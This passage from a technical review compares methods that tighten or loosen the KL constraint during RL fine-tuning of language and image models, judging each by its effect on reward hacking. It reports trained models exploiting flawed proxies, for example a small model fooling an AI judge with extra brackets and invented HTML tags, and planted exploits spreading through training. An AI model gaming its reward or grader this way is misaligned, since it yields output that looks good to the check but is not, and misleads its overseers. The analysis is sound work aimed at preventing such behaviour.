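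The bigger limitation is that the experiment barely tested relaxation. SAFE's average reward rose from 0.711 in the first third of training to 0.731 in the last third, or about 0.000015 per step, which is 1.5% of the target speed. The fast improvement came during warm-up, when the multiplier of 1.5 loosened the limit on a timer. After that, the PID rule must have tightened the limit most of the time. The results are therefore better evidence for restricting drift when progress stalls than for allowing more when progress is fast. Even that evidence is limited, because the task had no late breakthrough like the one in the puzzle run, which a tight limit might have prevented.

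The drift figures are hard to interpret. The table above gives SAFE a mean of −0.053, but another table in the paper gives 0.173 for what appears to be the same run. PPO's mean is 0.131 in both, so SAFE drifted less than PPO according to the first table and more according to the second. True KL divergence is never negative, though an estimate from samples can be, and Maity describes the estimate as a control signal, not a strict measure of divergence. At the end of training, the estimates were −0.054 for SAFE and 0.692 for PPO. If these are roughly right, SAFE matched PPO's reward with far less drift, which would be the best evidence for the controller as a whole.

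The experiment did not measure true reward. The same reward model supplied both the training signal and the reported results, and Maity writes that "we can only hypothesize" that SAFE is more robust to reward hacking. An appendix gives four reasons for the hypothesis, none of which is the speed-based limit. One is that SAFE stays closer to the reference policy than PPO does, but the table cited in support shows higher mean drift for SAFE.

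SAFE's reward might be steadier partly because its responses were consistently long, which would be worth checking. They averaged 127.3 tokens with a standard deviation of 3.1, while PPO's averaged 123.8 with a standard deviation of 12.6. These figures would fit a 128-token maximum that most of SAFE's responses reached. Wang, Hao and colleagues list a preference for long answers among the known biases of AI judges, and a reward model could share it.

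### Planted exploits under SAFE's rule

The planted-bias experiment provides the known exploits that SAFE's own test lacked. Wang, Hao and colleagues found that use of an exploit typically rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. If this means 40 percentage points of all responses, a bonus of 0.5 adds 0.4 × 0.5 / 100 = 0.002 to the proxy reward per step. That is twice SAFE's target, so if the rest of the reward were flat, the controller would loosen the limit while the exploit spread.

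The next table applies SAFE's rule to this speed and to the fastest and slowest spreads estimated earlier for a bonus of 0.5. It assumes that the base limit is 0.30 and that each rise lasts long enough for the averages to catch up, and it ignores the integral and derivative terms.

| Situation | Proxy speed | Multiplier | Limit if K_P = 1 | Limit if K_P = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 0 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
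| Three-part format | 0.0004 | 1.2 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| 40 points in 100 steps | 0.002 | 1.2 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Favoured words, HealthBench | 0.011 | 1.2 | 0.37 | 0.60 |

All three exploits get a looser limit than an honest plateau does. Even the three-part format, which spreads too slowly to meet the PID target, spreads fast enough for the phase detector to classify the run as climbing. For the exploit that gains 40 points in 100 steps, the detector would switch to climbing, and give the policy its extra allowance, about 22 steps after the rise began. The policy would keep that allowance until about 78 steps after the rise ended, when the exploit was already established.

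These comparisons depend on the reward scale. The planted-bias reward runs from 0 to 1.5. SAFE's reward came from a different model, and its average rose by only 0.02 between the first and last thirds of training. If SAFE's target suits a scale from 0 to 1, the equivalent for the planted-bias reward is 0.0015 per step, which the 40-point exploit still exceeds. A target based on the noise or usual rate of progress in a particular run might be very different.

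The 0.002 estimate is also approximate because Wang, Hao and colleagues measured shortcut use only among responses with a proxy reward of at least 0.99. A response that earns the bonus can reach that reward with a clean score of just 0.49, so the shortcut is overrepresented among these top-scoring responses. Suppose half of all responses have a clean score of at least 0.49 and a tenth have at least 0.99, whether or not they use the shortcut. If shortcut use rose from 20% to 60% among top-scoring responses, it would rise from 5% to 23% among all responses. That would add 0.0009 per step, slightly below SAFE's target. But the definition of onset also requires at least 16% of all responses to earn the bonus. If shortcut use started at 16% overall, a 40-point rise among top-scoring responses would bring it to 61% overall, adding 0.0023 per step. An estimate of 0.002 is therefore plausible for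 the period after onset.

### Other rules that relax on progress

Some related methods loosen the constraint for individual responses instead of for the whole run. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models*, set the penalty coefficient for each response to

$$\beta = \beta_0 - A,$$

where A is the response's advantage, which measures how far its reward is above the average for the same prompt. Responses that do better than average get a weaker penalty, and those that do worse get a stronger one. Their reasoning is that a high advantage marks a promising direction, while a low one is a reason to stay near the reliable reference model.

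This rule responds to an attempt's reward relative to its group, not to how fast the average reward is rising. It relaxes most for rare successes. GRPO divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so if one attempt in 16 succeeds, its advantage is about 3.9. If half succeed, each success has an advantage of 1, and if 15 succeed, about 0.26. With β₀ = 1, the coefficients for these successes would be −2.9, 0 and 0.74. A negative coefficient rewards the policy for moving away from the reference model. Fan and colleagues clip extreme advantages to keep training stable.

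For a real breakthrough, this timing is better than SAFE's, because the constraint is weakest when the policy first finds the solution and strengthens again as the solution becomes common. But the constraint is also weakest when the policy first finds an exploit. A rule based on speed responds only after the exploit has raised the average, whereas this one relaxes the penalty on the first success.

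Fan and colleagues report that a 2-billion-parameter image model trained this way matched details in the prompt better than models with 4.8 billion and 12 billion parameters. They also report a better trade-off between reward and diversity than with a fixed penalty. Unlike the SAFE experiment, theirs scored the images on several measures, which matters because one measure can improve while another gets worse. RAFT, one of the comparison methods, raised the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, from 29.27 to 29.35, but lowered ImageReward, a separate measure of human preference, from 0.97 to 0.22.

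*APO* (2025), a method for models that reason about images and text, weakens the KL penalty for correct answers to difficult problems. The stated reason is that the reference model gives such answers a low probability, so a full penalty holds back the most useful learning. The method discards problems on which every attempt succeeds, because weakening the penalty there made training less stable. Weakening the penalty on hard problems makes sense if the checker is reliable. If the checker is unreliable, an apparent success is most likely to be a hack when the problem is hard, and Deng and colleagues' simulator includes a mechanism by which hacks on hard problems could spread to easy ones.

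Another rule does use the speed of improvement, but its sign is unclear. Rahman (2025), in *PPO-BR*, adjusts PPO's clipping range, widening it when the policy's entropy is high. Rahman writes that the range should narrow when the reward stops improving, which is a relaxing rule, and one of the paper's equations does this. But the combined equation and the pseudocode subtract the reward term, so that faster improvement narrows the range:

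$$\epsilon_t = 0.2\,\left[1 + 0.5\tanh(h_t) - 0.3\tanh(g_t)\right].$$

Here h is the normalized entropy and g is the normalized improvement in reward, both between 0 and 1. Ignoring entropy, the range is 0.20 when reward plateaus and 0.15 when it improves fastest. If the reward term had a plus sign, the fastest improvement would widen the range to about 0.25.

Rahman reports gains over PPO on six control tasks, including an increase in average return from 1,600 to 2,100 for a simulated humanoid. A version that used only the reward signal was stable but took longer to reach its best performance. The clipping range narrowed as rewards levelled off, but falling entropy could have caused this whichever sign the reward term had. It is unclear which equation the code used, so these results are not evidence for or against relaxing the constraint. The tasks also had no separate true reward.

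### A comparison with the sign reversed

None of these experiments compares a relaxing rule with an otherwise identical tightening rule while measuring true reward. Reversing every sign in SAFE would not give a fair comparison, because of the integral term. With a base limit of 0.30, a K_I of 0.1 and the integral term's sum at −1, the relaxing version's limit ends at 0.20 and the reversed version's at 0.40, so the supposedly stricter rule would be looser late in the run.

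A cleaner experiment would turn off the integral and derivative terms, fix the phase multiplier and entropy factor at 1, and use PPO's ordinary critic. One group of runs would keep a fixed limit, another would use K_P = 50, and a third would use K_P = −50. A fourth would use K_P = −50 only when the proxy speed is above the target, so that the rule doesn't loosen on a plateau.

The experiment also needs a control for how loose the limit is on average. Each run in a fifth group would replay the sequence of limits recorded in a relaxing run with a different random seed. The two groups would have the same average limit, but the replayed limits would not respond to the rewards in their own runs. If the relaxing rule did better than a fixed limit but no better than the replayed limits, its success would come from allowing more drift, not from responding to how fast the proxy improved.

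The planted-bias setup suits this test because it records the clean reward, which the controller would not receive. The favoured words would provide a fast exploit and the three-part format a slow one. Runs without a bonus would show how much each rule delays real learning, and the puzzle task would add an abrupt breakthrough. Researchers could compare the final clean reward, the share of responses that use the exploit, and the number of steps needed to reach a given clean reward. They could also check the exploit counts by hand. In Wang, Hao and colleagues' study, five team members labelled 120 responses without knowing the training step, and for every response at least three of them agreed on how strongly the shortcut was present.

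The sign of K_P can matter only if the limit affects training. A pilot run without a limit would show how much drift accompanies the exploit, and the base limit should be set below that. For short phrases, this may mean going far below SAFE's minimum of 0.1 nats per token. The pilot would also provide a target speed suited to the reward scale.

Five seeds per group would probably be too few, because Deng and colleagues found that the median onsets of groups that size differed by 24% on average. If that difference shrinks with the square root of the group size, 20 seeds would reduce it to about 12%. Starting all the groups from the same checkpoints would save computation and remove some of the variation. For the favoured words on HealthBench, the checkpoints could come from step 60, about 30 steps before the onset.

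If the analysis here is right about proxy speed, the choice between tightening and relaxing the constraint when the proxy rises fast should matter most for the favoured words and the puzzle task. Tightening should give higher true reward with the favoured words, and relaxing should give higher true reward on the puzzle. All the rules should perform about equally with the three-part format, because that exploit barely changes how fast the proxy rises.

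## Tests of designs that tighten as reward rises

Several published methods constrain training more tightly as the proxy reward rises. Most respond to the level of the reward rather than how fast it is improving, so a fast gain tightens the constraint only because the policy reaches a high reward sooner. Those methods may do little to stop an exploit that develops early, while the reward is still low.

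### A target for each reward

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One proxy reward, METEOR, scored how closely a reply's wording matched a reference reply. The other proxy reward checked whether the reply had the same intent as the reference, such as asking a question. The true reward was the average of several other automatic measures of wording and variety, with no human ratings.

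In training on either proxy alone without a KL penalty, the true reward rose and then fell. The proxy's value when the true reward peaks is called its proxy point. On a surface fitted to the results of all these runs, the best pair of proxy values differed from the two separate proxy points. Training towards that pair worked better than training towards the separate points.

Their most successful method minimizes drift while requiring each proxy to equal its proxy point. Each proxy has a Lagrange multiplier ξ, which in simplified form follows

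$$\xi \leftarrow \xi + \eta\,(\theta - v),$$

where v is the proxy's current average, θ is its proxy point and η is a step size. The proxy's weight in training is tanh(ξ), which stays between −1 and 1. Below the proxy point the weight grows. Above it, the weight shrinks and can become negative, and training then pushes that reward down.

A reward target restricts high-reward exploits especially tightly. In the first section's example, a penalty coefficient of 0.2 let an exploit worth one extra point spread from 1% of responses to 60%. A target set at the resulting average reward also gives 60%. If the exploit's advantage doubles, its use rises under the fixed penalty and stays the same under a drift limit. Under the reward target, its use falls to 30%, because half as many responses now need to use the exploit to reach the same average reward.

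However, a reward target can't prevent the policy from raising its reward by exploiting flaws in the proxy. With a single proxy, the policy that reaches a given average reward with the least drift is also the best policy under an ordinary KL penalty of some strength. The benefit comes from stopping at a good point and balancing the proxies, rather than from a safer way of reaching the same reward.

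The multiplier is also slow to react to a fast gain, because it adds up past gaps like the integral part of a PID controller. Suppose the proxy starts at 0.30, its proxy point is 0.50, and ξ starts at zero. If the reward rises steadily, the gaps below and above 0.50 cancel only when it reaches 0.70, however fast it rises. The real overshoot should be smaller, since a shrinking weight slows the rise. Moskovitz and colleagues found that momentum in the multiplier's updates could keep the weights high for too long after the policy had met its targets, so they used very little momentum. Adding the derivative term that Stooke and colleagues use for safety cost would reduce the weight earlier when the reward approaches its target quickly. This rule would tighten based on proxy speed, but mainly near a level known to be dangerous.

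In the experiments, the method beat PPO with fixed weights and was more stable when training ran three times as long. A version that only required each proxy to reach its proxy point did nearly as well, although its intent score kept rising past that point. A third version, which maximized the proxies under a cap, did worse than both. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this to instability, since the objective pushes the rewards up while the constraints push them down.

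The targets have to be fairly accurate. Setting them 10% too low sped up early learning but led to a lower plateau, and setting them 10% too high allowed overoptimization. Finding them took ten runs with access to the true reward. Another version searched for them within a single run by measuring the true reward at several pairs of targets and moving towards the better ones. It did well and used 256,000 training steps, compared with about 1.4 million for ten exploratory runs and a final one. However, the range of sensible targets was so small that some of its initial guesses may already have been good.

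### A reward that flattens

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, restrain high rewards without measuring the true reward. Their method, Preference as Reward, replaces the proxy reward r with

$$\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where r_ref is the reward model's score for a reference-policy response to the same prompt. The result is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new response. At the start of training the two scores are about equal and the curve is at its steepest, so an extra point of proxy reward is worth 0.23. Once responses score four points above the reference, another point is worth only 0.01.

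Flattening the reward does not shrink the KL penalty, so it has much the same effect as raising β. Relative to the original reward, the effective coefficient is β divided by the curve's slope. The next table gives this coefficient for Fu and colleagues' β of 0.005, and for a delayed curve they also tested, 1/(1 + e^(−3(x−3))).

| Points above the reference | Effective β, Preference as Reward | Effective β, delayed curve |
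|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 14 |
| 2 | 0.048 | 0.037 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.037 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

Preference as Reward tightens steadily as the reward level rises. The delayed curve is very strict at first and loosest at three points above the reference. It produced lower win rates early in training and reward hacking later. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which an AI judge preferred the policy's response to the reference model's. These results are some evidence against loosening a constraint as reward rises, though the constraint here depended on the level of reward, not on how fast it was rising, and the delayed curve was also steeper at its midpoint.

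Fu and colleagues also tested whether limiting the reward helps in ordinary PPO. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward but improved the win rate, and a lower ceiling on the reward had a similar effect.

The most striking result comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of instructions for chatbots. After one pass through the training data, Gemma2-2B trained with Preference as Reward won 70.8% of comparisons with its starting model, after adjusting for length. With unshaped PPO, it won 0.1% because the model had collapsed. When asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, the collapsed model strung together phrases about celestial gardens and nebulae.

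A stronger KL penalty or an earlier checkpoint would probably have narrowed the gap considerably. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method barely improves the best checkpoint's win rate. Its main benefit is a longer period during which stopping training gives a good model.

Another bounded reward, clipped to within one standard deviation of its running average, gave a win rate of 0.0%, probably because the bounds rise with the reward. Rescaling by the lowest and highest rewards seen so far gave 67.0%. Unlike clipping, this rule tightens after a sudden gain, because a new highest reward widens the range. If the range grows from 5 points to 10, each point counts for half as much and the effective β doubles. But the rule's win rate declined during a second pass through the data, while that of Preference as Reward held up.

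Preference as Reward limits a fast gain more when it comes late in training. An exploit worth two points adds 0.38 to the reward of a response that was level with the reference, but only 0.04 to one that was already three points above. The method would therefore do little about early exploits like the warm closing in the planted-bias experiment, which took hold at step 68. Still, even an enormous exploit can add no more than 0.5 to a response that was level with the reference. Limiting late gains more than early ones is consistent with both the relaxing rule, which is meant to allow fast early learning, and the tightening rule, which is meant to guard against suspicious late gains.

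The constraint may tighten too late. Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's estimated preferences tracked the AI judge's until they reached about 0.8, then became unreliable. At an estimate of 0.8, the reward is 1.4 points above the reference, the curve still has 64% of its initial slope, and the effective β has risen only from 0.020 to 0.031.

Results with GRPO were weaker. A Llama model's win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 without shaping and ended at only 0.62 with it. For Qwen3-4B, the unshaped reward did slightly better. Fu and colleagues think much of the method's benefit comes from making the critic more stable, and GRPO has no critic. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards may also undo much of the flattening. In a group of two responses, shaped rewards of 0.982 and 0.993 give advantages of −1 and 1, the same as rewards of 0.50 and 0.73 would.

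### Penalties that vary between images

Two methods for training image generators set a different penalty for each image. The first, from Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, starts from a property of the best policy p* under a KL penalty:

$$r(x) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)} + \beta \log Z.$$

Z is too hard to compute, but it depends on the prompt and not on the image x, so subtracting the average over a group of images for the same prompt removes it. Training can then match differences in the model's log-ratios to differences in reward.

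The reference in this ratio follows the model as it trains, so Zhu and colleagues add a second penalty for moving away from the original generator. They multiply its strength by the image's reward, scaled from 0 to 1. An image with a reward of 0.2 gets 20% of the full penalty, and only a reward of 1 gets all of it. The penalty is never stricter than a fixed penalty at full strength, so the rule works by loosening the constraint on low-reward images.

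This is the reverse of Fan and colleagues' rule, which weakens the penalty for responses that beat their group's average. Both teams report good image quality, so a good overall result is weak evidence for either strengthening or weakening the penalty.

Zhu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on two proxies. GenEval checks whether an image contains the requested objects, colours and positions, and the other proxy checks whether requested text is legible. They measured quality separately, on other prompts.

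| Proxy | Method | Proxy reward | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | Original model | 0.63 | 5.39 | 0.87 |
| | DiffusionNFT | 0.92 | 5.30 | 0.63 |
| | Flow-GRPO, fixed KL penalty | 0.95 | 5.25 | 1.03 |
| | Centered Reward Distillation | 0.93 | 5.44 | 0.98 |
| Text | Original model | 0.59 | 5.39 | 0.87 |
| | DiffusionNFT | 0.97 | 4.89 | −0.81 |
| | Flow-GRPO, fixed KL penalty | 0.92 | 5.32 | 0.95 |
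| | Centered Reward Distillation | 0.92 | 5.33 | 0.87 |

The method avoided the loss of quality seen with DiffusionNFT, but Flow-GRPO with a fixed penalty did about as well on text. The table is therefore stronger evidence for having a penalty than for tying it to reward. In an ablation, the proxy rose faster with the reward-dependent penalty than with a fixed one, as expected, since the reward-dependent penalty is weaker on average. Zhu and colleagues judged the effect on quality only from sample images. They also added the rule to DiffusionNFT and got fewer plain white backgrounds, but the runs they compared differed in other settings too.

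The average penalty rises in proportion to the average reward, so it depends on how fast the reward is improving only through the reward's current level. In the puzzle run, such a rule would have spared almost all the failed programs and applied the full penalty to the rare correct ones. *APO*, described in the last section, does the opposite to help learning.

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, penalize only the images whose proxy rewards look suspicious. For each image they calculate

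$$U = w_{\text{proxy}} - \text{average of } w_{\text{other}},$$

where w is the share of the batch that the image beats according to a given reward model. An image that beats 95% of the batch on legible text, but only 20% on aesthetics and 30% on ImageReward, has a U of 0.70. At the start of training, the KL penalty applies only to the 10% of images with the highest U.

This gate can catch an exploit before the average reward moves, which a speed-based rule cannot do, but it becomes less effective as the exploit spreads. Suppose a share s of images use an exploit that puts them at the top of the proxy's ranking and leaves them average on the other measures. The average U of these images is then 0.5 − s/2, which falls from 0.45 when s is 10% to 0.05 when s is 90%. A gate that covers 10% of images also misses most of the images that use the exploit once half of all images do.

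The gate grows by a tenth when a batch's average U is above its recent maximum, and shrinks by a tenth when the average is below its recent minimum. The published formula makes this signal almost useless. Every reward model's win rates have the same average over a batch unless images tie, so average U is close to zero whatever the policy does. Ties at the top of the proxy's scale would push it below zero and shrink the gate just as the proxy approached its maximum. The code may calculate average U differently, and He and colleagues report that the penalized share stayed around 10%.

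GARDO also loosens the constraint by replacing the reference policy with the current one when the KL divergence passes a threshold, or after 100 steps if it has not. An exploit that caused fast drift could therefore trigger this replacement and become part of the new reference.

The next table shows He and colleagues' results with the same image model. HPSv3 predicts human preferences and has no part in the gate.

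| Training | Proxy reward, text | HPSv3, text | Proxy reward, GenEval | HPSv3, GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 0.95 | 6.73 |
| Fixed penalty | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

GARDO got nearly all of the proxy gain with much less damage than training without a penalty, although on GenEval its HPSv3 score still fell below the original model's. It is unclear how much the gate contributed to this result. The GARDO paper tested the method without its third component, a bonus for varied images, but that version still combined the gate with the resets.

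### Schedules and moving references

Each reset of the reference policy increases the total drift allowed. If training reaches the best policy each time, K rounds with coefficient β lead to the same policy as one round with coefficient β/K and the original reference. In the earlier example, the original reference uses the exploit 1% of the time, and the exploit earns one extra point. With a coefficient of 1, the trained policy uses it 2.7% of the time after one round, 7% after two, 60% after five and 99.6% after ten. Zhu and colleagues make the same calculation and warn that this accumulation encourages reward hacking.

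This equivalence is why *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* ran the schedule test mentioned in the first section. Dividing β by the round number beat a fixed β but did worse than resetting the reference, even though the schedule and the resets had the same ideal policy in every round. The test used a one-billion-parameter model that learned to summarize Reddit posts, with a larger reward model supplying the true reward. In the paper's main comparison, resets raised this model's win rate against the reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%. Resets also helped two of the other three models, but not the strongest.

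The path of training can matter even when the final constraint is equivalent. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, true reward depended only on drift.

The paper also measured how well the reward model predicted the larger model's preferences as the policy changed. After each reset, the proxy reward rose quickly and its gradient (the direction and steepness of its fastest increase) was large. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's responses. The proxy was therefore less reliable during fast gains in that run, which is a reason to let a policy settle before loosening the constraint, though it doesn't mean that the gains were false. Longer intervals between resets generally worked better but required more training. An earlier version of the method reset the reference when the reward stagnated, which is the opposite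 of what a relaxing rule would do.

### Penalizing the speed itself

The same paper proposes a penalty that is close to a direct tightening rule, though it presents the penalty as a way to find solutions where small changes to the model do not greatly change its reward. If J is the average proxy reward, training maximizes

$$J - \gamma\,\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2.$$

A plain gradient step with learning rate η raises the proxy objective J by about η‖∇J‖². The penalty, γ‖∇J‖², is therefore roughly γ/η times the proxy's speed of improvement, and it grows when the policy reaches a region where reward rises steeply.

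*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tests gradient regularization against actual reward hacking. Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters were trained to solve arithmetic word problems, graded by an exact checker in some runs and by a 1.5-billion-parameter AI judge in others. Without regularization, the smaller model learned to fool the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and the gradient grew as the hacking began. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

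| | Exact checker, 0.5B | Exact checker, 1.5B | AI judge, 0.5B | AI judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The gradient penalty gave the best accuracy in every column, including those where the checker was reliable. This is the most encouraging result for tightening, but the evidence is indirect. The runs used the Adam optimizer, whose steps do not simply follow the size of the gradient, so gradient size is only loosely related to how fast the proxy improves. The penalty may also help by steering the policy towards different solutions rather than slowing it down. According to the paper, a flaw in the proxy could itself be flat. An exploit that worked in many slightly different forms might escape the penalty.

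GradNorm, a method for training one network on several tasks, applies a related idea to competing objectives. It compares each task's current loss with its initial loss and gives a smaller share of the gradient to tasks that have improved more. If the loss for correct formatting has fallen to 20% of its initial value and the loss for correct answers to 80%, then in the simplest setting the target gradient would be four times as large for answers as for formatting. This could help when the easier reward is the flawed one. In the arithmetic runs with an exact checker, the unregularized 0.5B model concentrated too much on its formatting rewards and lost some accuracy as a result.

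But GradNorm measures total progress since the start, so it reacts only gradually to a sudden gain. It would also slow progress on correctness if correctness were improving faster than formatting. Because it works by comparing objectives, a designer with a single proxy reward would have to add a second objective, such as staying near the reference policy.

### What tightening costs

The table of arithmetic results also gives a rough measure of how much accuracy is lost by applying the KL penalty when the reward is sound, or omitting it when the reward is hackable. With the exact checker, the penalty lowered accuracy by 7.9 points for the smaller model and 0.5 points for the larger one. With the judge, it raised accuracy by 3.5 points for the smaller model and 53.6 points for the larger one. By the decision rule from the section on fast proxy gains, the penalty is worth using if the chance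 that the reward is hackable exceeds 69% for the smaller model, but only 0.9% for the larger one. These figures come from fixed, untuned penalties and, for the larger model, from single runs, but they suggest that the level of suspicion needed to justify a penalty varies between runs.

A penalty that slows learning can add many training steps, even when the policy eventually catches up. In He and colleagues' tests with DiffusionNFT, the GenEval score reached 0.94 after 400 steps without a penalty. With a fixed penalty, it reached 0.72 after 400 steps and 0.90 after 1,200.

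A rule that does not measure the true reward cannot avoid false alarms. GARDO's gate always penalizes some images, even in a batch with no exploits. A speed-based rule would instead concentrate its false alarms in the periods when the policy was learning most. In the earlier illustration, 70% of the fast periods late in training reflected genuine improvement.

A penalty can also make it harder for a model to learn a new ability. In one test, He and colleagues trained the image model to draw between one and nine objects, then asked it to draw ten, which the original model managed 1% of the time. Accuracy was 28% after training without a penalty and 9% with a fixed penalty of 0.04. GARDO, which used the same coefficient but applied it to few images and reset the reference model, reached 38%.
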